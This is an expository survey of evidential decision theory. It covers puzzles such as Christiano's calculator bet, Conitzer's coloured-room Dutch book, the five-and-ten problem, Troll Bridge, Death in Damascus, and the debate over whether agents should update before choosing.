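The trouble can arise even when every possible world contains the same number of observers, unlike in Sleeping Beauty. Christiano showed this with a bet on a mathematical statement, X. An agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in X and checks it on a calculator that randomly gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. The calculator displays "true". The agent can now accept a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

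An agent without copies should refuse, because the bet is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01. Christiano makes four assumptions under which EDT recommends accepting it:

1. The agent cares about the total winnings of all its copies, and not especially about its own.
2. The universe is so large that it contains many copies of the agent, N in all, who face the same decision.
3. The agent treats uncertainty about mathematics in the same way as uncertainty about facts.
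4. The agent first updates on what it has seen, and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that act.

The agent treats its choice as evidence about every copy whose display also shows "true". There are 0.99N of these copies if X is true and 0.01N if X is false.

| | X is true | X is false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if these copies bet | +$0.99N | −$10N | |
| Credences after updating | 0.99 | 0.01 | +$0.88N |
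| Credences before updating | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$4.5N |

An agent that updates first therefore accepts. It would even risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if it were 99.99% sure of X, because it counts the calculator's answer twice, once when it raises its credence in X to 0.99 and again when it works out how many copies would be betting. An agent that uses its earlier credences counts the answer only once, so it will risk up to $99 to win $1, the right odds for someone who is 99% sure.

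The total number of copies is N whether or not X is true, so an agent that sees "true" should update its credence in X to 0.99 under both the self-indication assumption and the self-sampling assumption with a wider reference class. Under the self-sampling assumption with the minimal reference class, its credence stays at 0.5, because some copies see "true" in either case.

Christiano concludes that an agent that follows EDT shouldn't update on observations before it calculates expected utilities. In his view, updating describes part of that calculation, in which the agent weighs each possibility by the number of copies who would have seen the same thing. If "belief" means the odds at which someone would bet, beliefs result from applying EDT and are not an input to it. Evidentialists would therefore have no real choice about whether to be updateless, though they could still disagree about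 how much to care about copies who observed something different.

One objector replied that the double counting is justified because the calculator's answer is relevant both to how likely X is and to how many copies would bet, which are separate questions. If the agent thinks X is 99% likely, it should expect nearly all its copies to win, and it should also expect few of them to be betting if X is false.

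This coherently describes what the agent believes after it sees the display. But if the copies use the same reasoning for many unrelated statements, half of which are true, they lose about $4.5N per statement on average. The same disagreement arises in XOR blackmail, where paying looked best after the letter arrived and refusing looked best before.

Whether the agent accepts also depends on whose choices it takes its own choice to be evidence about. Suppose the copies whose displays show "false" can make the corresponding bet against X, and the agent thinks they will bet if and only if it does. If they all bet, 0.99N copies win $1 each and 0.01N lose $1,000 each, whether or not X is true. The total is −$9.01N, so the agent refuses even if it has updated its credence in X.

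A lottery example makes the combination of updating and EDT look worse. An agent that wants to give as much as possible to charity can donate $10 or spend it on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also commit to creating 1,000 copies of itself, all in its present state of mind, if the ticket wins. On the self-indication assumption, its credence in winning, given this plan, is (0.01 × 1,001)/(0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1), or 91%. EDT therefore values the plan at $91 and recommends it, although making copies after the draw doesn't make the ticket more likely to win. The agent resembles the prisoner who pays for extra red lights so that each one is less alarming.

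### White, black and grey rooms

Using the minimal reference class solves the calculator problem without giving up updating altogether. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that this isn't always enough. Researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and make her forget Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. The four possible sequences are equally likely:

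| | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |

On Sunday, Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite color to Monday's. She knows all this from the start.

| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite color |
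|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −$24 | +$9 and +$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out the black-then-grey sequence, and the other three sequences each contain one white room. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each is 1/3 likely, so Beauty's credence that Tuesday's room is the opposite color is 2/3.

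If Beauty follows CDT, she considers only the present bet, which is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −$2, so she refuses. If she follows EDT, she also treats her choice as evidence about what she would choose in the black room. Her situation there is symmetrical, so she expects to make the same choice. Accepting is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = $4, and she accepts. She would accept in a black room for the same reason, so she is certain to lose $2 overall.

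Conitzer attributes the problem to a kind of selection bias. Beauty visits a black room in three of the four sequences, and accepting the bet there loses money only in the sequence of black and then grey. Being in a white room rules out that sequence and no other, so when she takes her choice there as evidence about what she does in black rooms, she considers only the cases in which the bet pays off.

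Briggs's proof doesn't apply because it assumes that Beauty always has the same evidence when she wakes. Beauty could escape the Dutch book by treating her choice in the white room as no evidence about her choice in the black room. The bet would then be worth −$2 to her, as it is under CDT. But complete independence is hard to justify. Conitzer compares her to someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on Kim's left and becomes more confident that Kim would be kind to other people on the left, but not to people on the right. Independence would be reasonable if a brain scan showed that Beauty used separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms, but not if it showed that the color of the room had no influence on her decisions.

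EDT can recommend accepting even if her choices in the two rooms are imperfectly linked. Suppose that accepting in the white room, instead of refusing, raises her credence that she accepts in the black room by d. Accepting is then better than refusing by 2/3 × (9 + 9d) − 1/3 × 24 = 6d − 2 dollars, so EDT recommends it whenever d is above 1/3.

Using the minimal reference class doesn't prevent the loss, since seeing a white room rules out a sequence under every rule. An agent that doesn't update avoids the loss. By her Sunday credences, accepting in both rooms is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −$3, so she refuses. This supports Christiano's view that evidentialists shouldn't update on observations before applying EDT.

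Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer describes two Beauties who can't communicate and who both want to maximize the balance of a shared bank account. Researchers wake only the Beauty in the white room with probability 1/4, only the one in the black room with probability 1/4, and both at once with probability 1/2. If each thinks that the other will choose as she does, they accept the same Dutch book. Conitzer grants that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality when two people share it, since rational people can do badly together in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike the prisoners, however, the Beauties have the same goal.

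### A defence of updating

DiGiovanni thinks that evidentialists can keep updating. He first defends this with a reply that evidentialists can also give about XOR blackmail. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday to avoid the sure loss, she should, but if she hasn't, she can only choose whether to accept the bet in front of her when she wakes. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday, or to give weight to a way the coin might have landed but didn't.

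DiGiovanni also objects to choosing an updating rule by how well it works with EDT. The double counting arises only if the agent follows EDT and cares about its copies. If avoiding it were a reason not to update, people's credence in X would depend on their decision theory and on how selfish they were. He finds this bizarre, because neither has any bearing on whether X is true.

Agents that don't update can also do badly by their own standard. DiGiovanni, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that EDT with the minimal reference class is compatible with the best policy under two conditions. Agents must make the same choice if and only if they are in exactly the same epistemic situation, and the agent must care about all of them equally. The first condition fails in Conitzer's colored rooms example because Beauty makes the same choice with different evidence.

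DiGiovanni adds a case in which people have the same evidence but might make different choices. Ten people close their eyes, and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten get one. Everyone with a jacket can accept a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25 for each person.

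You find that you have a jacket. With the minimal reference class, your credence in heads stays at 1/2, because somebody gets a jacket either way. If you are sure that the other nine would choose as you do, and you care about their money as much as your own, the bet is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −$2.50 to you, so you refuse it. If accepting makes you only 30 percentage points more confident that each of them accepts, the bet is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = $0.65, so you accept. You also accept if you don't care about the others' money. If you update by the self-indication assumption instead, your credence in heads is 1/11, and you refuse in all three cases.

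A critic replied that a flaw in one theory doesn't excuse the same flaw in another. The critic argued that an agent can count its copies in its credences or in its utilities, but shouldn't do both, because that counts them twice. DiGiovanni answered that an updating rule is for forming beliefs about the world, while EDT is for choosing what to do given those beliefs. He doesn't accept that combining them should lead to the bets that looked best in advance.

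DiGiovanni's argument is more convincing about belief than about choice. An agent that sees "true" on its display can be 99% confident of X and still use its earlier credences to choose a policy. Updateless EDT requires only that the agent choose its policy this way, and DiGiovanni notes that the choice of updating rule makes no difference to someone who follows updateless EDT. So his objection to tailoring beliefs to a decision theory doesn't show that the agent should accept the calculator bet. To defend accepting it, he must rely on his other claim, that an agent has no reason to judge an act from a standpoint it no longer occupies.

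Another commenter pointed out that an agent that foresees such bets has reason to make itself updateless now. If most agents do this, most of those who exist later will have stopped updating long ago, which would be surprising if updating were correct. DiGiovanni agreed that the agent should bind itself, but only to the credences it has at that time. He sees no reason to set aside what he has already learned, since no predecessor bound him. The commenter replied that DiGiovanni could still act as if his younger self had made such a commitment, and could regard its failure to do so as a mistake he can now correct.

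## What happens when beliefs about a choice help to fix that choice?

To follow EDT, an agent needs credences about what will happen if it performs each act, including the acts it won't perform. These credences help determine which act it performs, and it can test only the credences about that act. Two agents can therefore face the same options, follow EDT correctly and keep acting differently forever, without either seeing anything that contradicts its beliefs.

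### Acts of probability zero

Jeffrey's formula is undefined for an act that the agent gives zero credence. For example, if an agent is certain that it will take the bus rather than walk, the ratio that defines P(S|walk) is 0/0 for every state S. The agent can't work out what walking is worth, so it can't conclude that the bus is better.

People are rarely this certain about what they will do, but a computer program that knows its own code might be. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in describing good reasoning by agents that are part of their environment, notes that traditional models treat the agent as acting on the world from outside. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why this matters for EDT. If the program and its surroundings are deterministic, a sufficiently accurate description of them assigns probability zero to every act except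 the one the program will perform.

Adding a little uncertainty makes the values defined, but they can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. The better act is worth 10 and the worse one 5, but having to repair damage from the rays reduces the value by 20. Given that the agent takes the better act, it is sure that it has been hit, so the value of that act is 10 − 20 = −10, and EDT recommends the worse act. The agent's belief is correct, because an agent that reasons like this would take the better act only if something had gone wrong.

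### Can people predict a choice while they are making it?

Some philosophers think people who are deliberating shouldn't have credences about what they will choose. If they are right, no option A has a probability P(A), which looks even worse for EDT than a few options having probability zero. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this view. On the weak version, the person doesn't give any option a credence of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defend, the person gives the options no credences at all.

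Their arguments start from the idea that the bets people would accept reveal their credences. Suppose you prefer B to A, but would do A if a bet on it gained you more than 4. You would pay 10 for a bet that returns 15 if you do A, because you could then do A and gain 5. You would not pay 4 for a bet that returns 6, because you would gain only 2. Both bets have the same odds, so Spohn concludes that your willingness to bet on A depends on the gain and doesn't reveal a credence. Rabinowicz replies that you would accept the first bet only if you were confident that you would then do A.

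Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates a different argument. Say A is worth 10 to you and B is worth 4, and someone offers you a bet that returns 5 if you do A. You should be willing to pay up to 5 for the bet, since you can guarantee a win by doing A, which you prefer anyway. If the highest price you would pay measures your credence that you will do A, you must be certain that you will. But Levi holds that an act isn't an option if you are certain you won't perform it, which excludes B. The same reasoning excludes every act that isn't best, so a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this by denying that you should have credences about your options.

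Rabinowicz objects that you can be willing to take the bet and do A without being willing to take the bet on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi answers that the combination is by hypothesis an option you can choose, so you have no reason to doubt that A will follow. If you do doubt it, he says, you are predicting what you will do rather than deliberating about it. He adds that he considers credences about one's options useless in deliberation, but never meant to call them incoherent.

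Philosophers still disagree about whether to ban credences about one's own options during deliberation. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the arguments for the ban from betting and several others, and suggests many uses for these credences. According to Vavova, Hájek also thinks the ban conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory. Liu and Price defend the ban as a consequence of the special way people know their own present states of mind.

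EDT's formula uses P(S|A) and never P(A), so it doesn't require agents to have credences about their own acts. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have credences about consequences conditional on its acts but none about the acts themselves, as long as the missing credences could be filled in consistently. Levi accepts a rule that evaluates options this way and rejects only Jeffrey's full theory, in which acts have unconditional credences like any other proposition.

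An agent that has no credences about its own choice has to be careful, though, because its other beliefs can imply them. Suppose a participant in Newcomb's problem thinks that the opaque box is 90% likely to be full if they take one box and 10% likely if they take both. Suppose they also think that people take one box 90% of the time when the opaque box is full and 10% of the time when it is empty, and that they themselves are typical. Let p be the probability that they take one box and f the probability that the opaque box is full. Then f = 0.1 + 0.8p and p = 0.1 + 0.8f. The only solution is p = f = 0.5, so the participant now has a credence about their own choice. Levi thinks that the usual descriptions of Newcomb's problem rely on such credences, and concludes that it isn't a proper decision problem. But a participant who learns only how accurate the predictor is for each choice doesn't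 need these credences, and EDT still recommends taking one box.

Treating conditional credences as basic also helps with acts of probability zero. An agent can be certain that it won't walk and still have a credence that it will get wet given that it walks. But the laws of probability barely constrain this credence. As Khan notes, Huttegger requires it to be continuous with the credences the agent would have if walking were slightly probable. This requirement would not help the agent that worries about cosmic rays, because rays remain the only explanation for the better act, however small that act's probability becomes.

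### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table, and it should obviously take the ten. But let c be the agent's credence that it will get nothing if it takes the ten. Taking the ten then has an expected value of 10 × (1 − c), and taking the five has a value of 5, so EDT recommends the five whenever c is above 0.5.

Suppose that two agents face this choice every day, one with a c of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The first takes the five and gets $5. It expected $5 whether or not its suspicion about the ten was true, so its c stays at 0.6 and it takes the five again the next day. The second takes the ten, gets $10 and learns that the suspicion was false. Agents that are too optimistic about an act find out by trying it, but excessive pessimism goes uncorrected because it keeps agents from trying the act.

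A pessimistic agent that plans ahead might still try the ten to learn from it. If c is 0.6, one trial costs $1 on average and has a 40% chance of revealing how to gain an extra $5 on every later day. The trial is worthwhile if the agent expects to face the choice at least once more. If c is 0.99, the trial costs $4.90 on average, and the agent must expect to face the choice at least 100 times. If c is 1, the agent never tries the ten.

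An agent can also reach the wrong answer by logic alone. In formal logic, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the ten. Suppose a program looks for a proof that it gets $5 if it takes the five and $0 if it takes the ten. It takes the five if such a proof exists, and the ten otherwise.

The program will take the five because of *Löb's theorem*, a result about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. According to the theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Suppose the program's statement has a proof. Then the program takes the five and gets $5, which makes the first half true. It doesn't take the ten, which makes the second half true. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The program can prove this from its own code, so by Löb's theorem it can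 also prove the statement, and it therefore takes the five.

An online essay, *Troll Bridge*, calls such proofs *spurious*. They can also make the untaken act look good. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, because anything follows from a contradiction, a program that always outputs "Low" would provably get the best possible payoff if it output something else.

The usual remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately performs any act that it proves it won't perform. An agent whose reasoning is consistent will then never find such a proof. In the program above, a proof of the statement would no longer guarantee that the program takes the five, so the argument fails. For an agent with credences, the rule is to perform any act to which it assigns a credence of zero, which ensures that EDT's formula is always defined.

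Random exploration works in a similar way. An agent that occasionally picks an act at random will eventually take the ten and learn that it pays $10. Exploration also helps the agent that worries about cosmic rays. Suppose rays make it take the better act once in a million times, and exploration makes it take that act once in a hundred. If it takes the better act, the probability that rays have hit it is then only about 0.01%. The act's expected value is therefore almost 10, and EDT recommends it.

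### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads EDT to a bad choice. *Troll Bridge* describes a version in which an agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and not crossing has a utility of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, which has a utility of −10.

The agent gives a credence of 1 to anything it can prove and 0 to anything it can disprove. If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses, and if its credence that it won't cross is 0, it stays. Otherwise it does whatever has the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll's idea of a bad reason is crossing because of the chicken rule. The agent knows all this, and reasons as follows:

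1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. Either crossing had the higher expected utility or my credence that I would cross was 0.
3. Given the proof, my credence in getting −10 if I cross is 1, so crossing didn't have the higher expected utility.
4. My credence that I would cross must therefore have been 0. I crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
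5. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent therefore does not cross. If its logic is consistent, its credence that it will cross is never 0, so the chicken rule never applies. An agent that crossed because it expected to do well would get 10.

The agent refuses to cross because it is sure that the explosion would happen if it did, so it would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit. A merely cautious agent might reasonably worry that the chicken rule could apply, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but it would weigh that risk against the benefit of crossing. *Troll Bridge* compares the refusal to the smoking lesion case. The agent treats crossing as a sign of an internal fault, as a smoker might treat smoking as a sign of the lesion.

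A commenter defends the agent's reasoning by arguing that an agent that crosses must have trusted its own consistency, and only an inconsistent agent could prove its own consistency. The reply is that people shouldn't evaluate options this way. A chess player who assumed they would make a certain move only if they had gone mad would expect to play the rest of the game badly, and would reject the move without examining it. But the player has to work out the move's consequences before they can tell whether making it would be mad.

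### What would let the agent cross?

Step 3 depends on the ratio definition of conditional credence. If the agent is certain that crossing leads to −10, its credence that it crosses and gets something else is 0. As long as its credence that it crosses is above 0, the ratio formula then gives P(−10|cross) = 1. Treating conditional credences as basic isn't enough to avoid this, because philosophers who do so usually keep the ratio formula wherever it is defined.

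*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, another online essay, makes the more radical proposal that the agent's credence in getting −10, given that it crosses, could stay low even after it has proved that crossing leads to −10. The essay argues for this using bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't cross. If crossing never ends badly in practice, someone who keeps betting that it will loses money, whatever the agent has proved.

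Step 3 would then fail, so the agent would never find the proof. Its conditional credences and its logic would disagree only in a situation that never occurs. This matters because the essay also argues that bettors can Dutch-book an agent whose expectations about its acts differ from its conditional credences. The essay only sketches this proposal and doesn't offer a working version. The proposal also conflicts with Rabinowicz's condition that an agent's credences should be part of some complete set that obeys the ratio formula.

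Exploration doesn't help, because if the troll also punishes random crossings, the agent can give essentially the same proof, with exploration as another bad reason it might have crossed. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that gradually learns which mathematical statements to trust might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can get across the bridge if it starts out optimistic. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. This is the five-and-ten problem again, except that exploring now confirms the learner's mistaken pessimism. An action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Nozick's predictor, like the troll, penalizes choosing at random.

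Random exploration can also be dangerous, because an agent that tries everything would eventually press even a button that destroys the world. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth more than they lose by experimenting, as in the calculation about the $10 bill. Such an agent avoids the button if it suspects what the button does, but it also never tests a harmless act that it wrongly believes to be disastrous.

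When an agent does try both acts, conditional credences seem to have an advantage. The essay describes a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in one box and up to $10 in the other. An agent with separate beliefs about what the act it didn't choose would have paid may take one box, get $10, and conclude that taking both would have paid $11. Nothing it sees later has to change that belief. Conditional credences are tested only against rounds in which the agent performs the act in question. It gets $10 whenever it takes one box and $1 whenever it takes both, so it learns to expect those payoffs.

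### Death in Damascus

In the cases so far, the agent's belief makes one choice look good and keeps it looking good. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978, leaning towards either choice can make the other look better. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he will look for her, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. Khan gives survival a utility of 10 and fleeing a cost of 1:

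| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Let x be Tereza's credence that Death will be in Aleppo if she stays, and y her credence that he will be in Aleppo if she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y, so EDT recommends staying if x + y is above 0.9. If Death is right 99% of the time about either choice, x is 0.01 and y is 0.99. Staying is then worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so EDT recommends staying. It gives the same recommendation whenever Death is equally accurate about both choices, because x + y is then 1. Her chance of survival is the same either way, and staying saves the fare.

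If fleeing carries no penalty and Death is equally accurate about both choices, EDT is indifferent between the two cities. If he is instead right about 99% of people who stay and 95% of people who flee, fleeing is worth 0.5 and staying 0.1, so EDT recommends fleeing.

CDT uses Tereza's unconditional credence q that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10q and fleeing 9 − 10q, so staying is better if q is above 0.45. But the more she expects to stay, the more she expects Death to be in Damascus, which lowers q. Once q falls below 0.45, fleeing looks better, but as she comes to expect that she will flee, q rises again. Some causal theorists conclude that she should choose at random, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. On these figures, the two acts are equally good when that probability is about 0.45, though Khan gives 0.474 using a method of Joyce's.

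Khan asks whether self-knowledge could make EDT agree with CDT here, as Huttegger argued it could in Newcomb's problem. On Huttegger's account, x and y move towards each other as Tereza learns about herself. Khan considers the case where they move by equal amounts and so meet at their average. Their sum then never changes, so EDT's advice doesn't change either. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99, they meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4. If they start at 0.01 and 0.85, they meet at 0.43, where staying is worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7. EDT recommends staying in the first case and fleeing in the second, both before and after she deliberates.

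In Newcomb's problem, EDT's advice depends on the difference between two credences, which always disappears when they converge. In Death in Damascus, it depends on their sum, which can stay the same as they converge. Khan proves that this holds for a family of similar problems. If survival has utility a, death has utility b, and fleeing lowers utility by c, the threshold for the sum is (a − b − c)/(a − b).

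The answer also depends on how the credences converge. If only x moves, from 0.01 to 0.99, Tereza ends up almost certain that Death is in Aleppo, so she stays. If only y moves, from 0.99 to 0.01, she ends up almost certain that he is in Damascus, so she flees. Khan sees no reason for her to trust one starting credence more than the other, which favors moving both equally. EDT would match the causal theorists' random choice only if her credences converged to exactly the right point, and Khan thinks any process designed to bring them there would look forced. The tickle defence therefore doesn't show that EDT and CDT agree in general, even for agents who come to know themselves fully.

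### Agents that learn a model of themselves

So far, the agents' credences about themselves have mostly been stipulated. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that learn such credences. Most reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, treat their own behavior as separate from the world they predict. The agents in this theory instead have beliefs about "universes" that include themselves, and they predict both their own actions and their observations. Their actions can then be evidence about other agents, and they choose as EDT recommends. Two copies of such an agent would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would expect the other to make the same choice it does.

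These agents also tend to assume that others resemble them. Meulemans and colleagues study idealized agents that give more credence to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents start out treating their own choices as evidence about other agents' choices. An evidentialist could welcome this as a principled way to decide whom an agent resembles, though it depends on accepting that simpler universes are more likely.

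Their main result about learning is that the agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent follows the best policy given its beliefs about the universe and itself. The result requires the true universe to be among the hypotheses that each agent considers. But a policy can be best given an agent's beliefs even if some of them are false and the agent never tests them. For example, the pessimist who takes $5 every day predicts its own behavior and income perfectly, but never tests its beliefs about the alternative.

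The same can happen in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent is playing with a copy of itself, but it thinks its partner might instead be a player that always defects. Let c now be its credence that the partner is a copy. If the agent considers only the present round, cooperating has an expected value of 2c and defecting has a value of 1, so it cooperates if c is above 0.5. If c is 0.4, both copies defect. Each copy expected its partner to defect under either hypothesis, so its credence stays at 0.4 and both keep defecting.

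Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, doubt that a practical agent could meet the requirement about hypotheses. The real world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no manageable list of hypotheses will include an exact description of it. The researchers built agents based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent can avoid assigning probabilities to some possibilities and choose the policy with the best worst case.

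Aryal and colleagues tested one agent on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which can include choosing at random. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which maximizes its average reward. They count this as an advantage over CDT. EDT has the same threshold for these prizes, so the agent does no better than EDT here, although they say that EDT takes one box for the wrong reason. The experiment also doesn't show that an agent can learn how its choices relate to a prediction, because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

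Another of their experiments does involve learning, though not about the agent itself. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and in "risky" worlds the one that usually gives the higher reward occasionally loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1% were. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it fall short of the best policy by a median of about 40 units of reward, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

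This kind of caution would not help with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that couldn't rule out getting nothing for taking the $10 bill, and did not assign a probability to that outcome, would judge the bill by its worst case. It would take the $5 every time, no matter how many days it had left to learn what it would get for taking the $10.

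## Is any framing privileged?

The pessimist who takes the $5 bill every day has coherent credences and follows EDT correctly. Anyone who thinks the pessimist is making a mistake needs a further standard for judging framings. Philosophers have proposed several, and most rule out framings that nearly everyone would reject. But the standards strong enough to settle Newcomb's problem rest on assumptions that one side disputes.

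### Advice relative to credences

Subjectivists think EDT doesn't need to provide such a standard. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells describes a rational person as someone who does whatever makes the best consequences most probable, by that person's own assessments. Whether those assessments are sound is a separate question. Jeffrey (1999) agrees, in keeping with his comparison of decision theory to logic.

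Credences can still be criticized. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Paul Horwich's observation that we can call an act irrational because it rests on irrational beliefs, even if it was the right act given those beliefs. If someone gives up smoking because they have misjudged what quitting would show about their genes, an evidentialist can say that they reasoned badly about the evidence but chose correctly given what they believed.

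On its own, the subjectivist view rules out only incoherence. Anyone who accepts both assumptions that Wolpert and Benford showed to conflict is incoherent, but the pessimist isn't, and neither is a doctor who withholds a useful drug because she has applied the wrong death rates to her patient. The view also doesn't settle whether the homeowner in XOR blackmail should judge her choice from before or after the letter arrives, since her credences are coherent at both times.

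### Using all the evidence

A stricter standard is the *total evidence requirement*, under which an agent's credences should take account of everything the agent knows. The doctor violates this requirement if she knows how the earlier doctors chose their patients but ignores it. So does a participant in Newcomb's problem who knows which group the predictor has put them in but still uses the predictor's overall accuracy.

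In both examples, using more evidence brings EDT into line with CDT. The tickle defence implies that this always happens. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, replies that it won't if the predictor responds both to the participant's inclination and to whether they follow through on it. Before they act, participants can notice their inclination but not whether they will follow it.

Stern also describes a case in which the extra evidence creates the disagreement. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because their low weight is then likely due to smoking rather than to a dangerous genetic condition. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant and must decide whether to start.

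Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, whether or not their mothers smoke, and that all babies with the condition are underweight. Among the rest, half of smokers' babies and a tenth of non-smokers' babies are underweight. Of every 1,000 babies born to smokers, 550 are underweight, and 100 of these (18%) have the condition. Of every 1,000 born to non-smokers, 190 are underweight, and 100 of these (53%) have the condition. If the woman uses everything she knows, smoking is good news about her baby's genes, and EDT recommends it if she cares enough about the condition. Most people would think this terrible advice, because smoking can't change the baby's genes. The total evidence requirement doesn't rule out this recommendation, because she has met it.

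Ignoring what an act would reveal can also look foolish. *Egan and Agents* discusses a case due to the philosopher Andy Egan, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose killing the psychopaths is worth 10 to him if he survives, dying is worth −100, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but 0.9 given that he presses. CDT initially values pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it recommends pressing. EDT values pressing at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so it recommends not pressing, which most people think is right.

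*Egan and Agents* tries to keep this verdict while avoiding EDT's usual advice in medical cases. In an example it takes from Price, a chocolate lover learns that a hidden bodily state causes both a desire for chocolate and, later, a migraine. Suppose the state is present in 90% of people who eat chocolate and 20% of those who don't. If the chocolate lover has the state, imagining that they abstain gives them a credence of only 0.2 that they have it. If they don't have it, imagining that they eat the chocolate gives them a credence of 0.9 that they do. So they know in advance that one side of EDT's comparison will mislead them. The paper proposes replacing the two conditional credences with equal, fictitious ones when choosing, which favors eating the chocolate.

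The test requires the chocolate lover to know that eating doesn't cause the state. *Egan and Agents* concedes that this borrows from CDT, but defends the test as a way of using evidence well. One-boxers can object that the evidence isn't misleading in the ordinary sense. Four out of five people who abstain don't have the state, and the original credences match that frequency.

### What counts as a genuine decision?

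Jeffrey later tried to protect EDT by restricting the problems to which it applies. His chapter *Decision* starts from the idea that deliberation changes how likely a person thinks each act is. In a genuine decision, any changes in their other credences should follow from these changes, so their credences about the world *given* each act should stay constant as the probability of the act varies. Jeffrey calls this condition *rigidity*.

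He also uses rigidity to distinguish causes from effects in terms of credences alone. Suppose I think a plant is 90% likely to survive if I water it and 10% likely if I don't. If my credence that I will water it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, these two figures don't change, but my credence that I watered it, given that it survives, rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. Watering counts as the cause because the credences conditional on whether I water the plant stay constant.

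The smoking lesion case fails this condition. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker with the bad form of a gene has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 50% and 1%. A smoker who is 30% confident of having the bad form should think cancer 9.3% likely if they continue and 2.5% likely if they quit. Both figures would move to 20% if they became certain of having the bad form, and to 1% if they became certain of having the good form. Their credences in cancer given each act would therefore change during deliberation, because they were learning about their genes.

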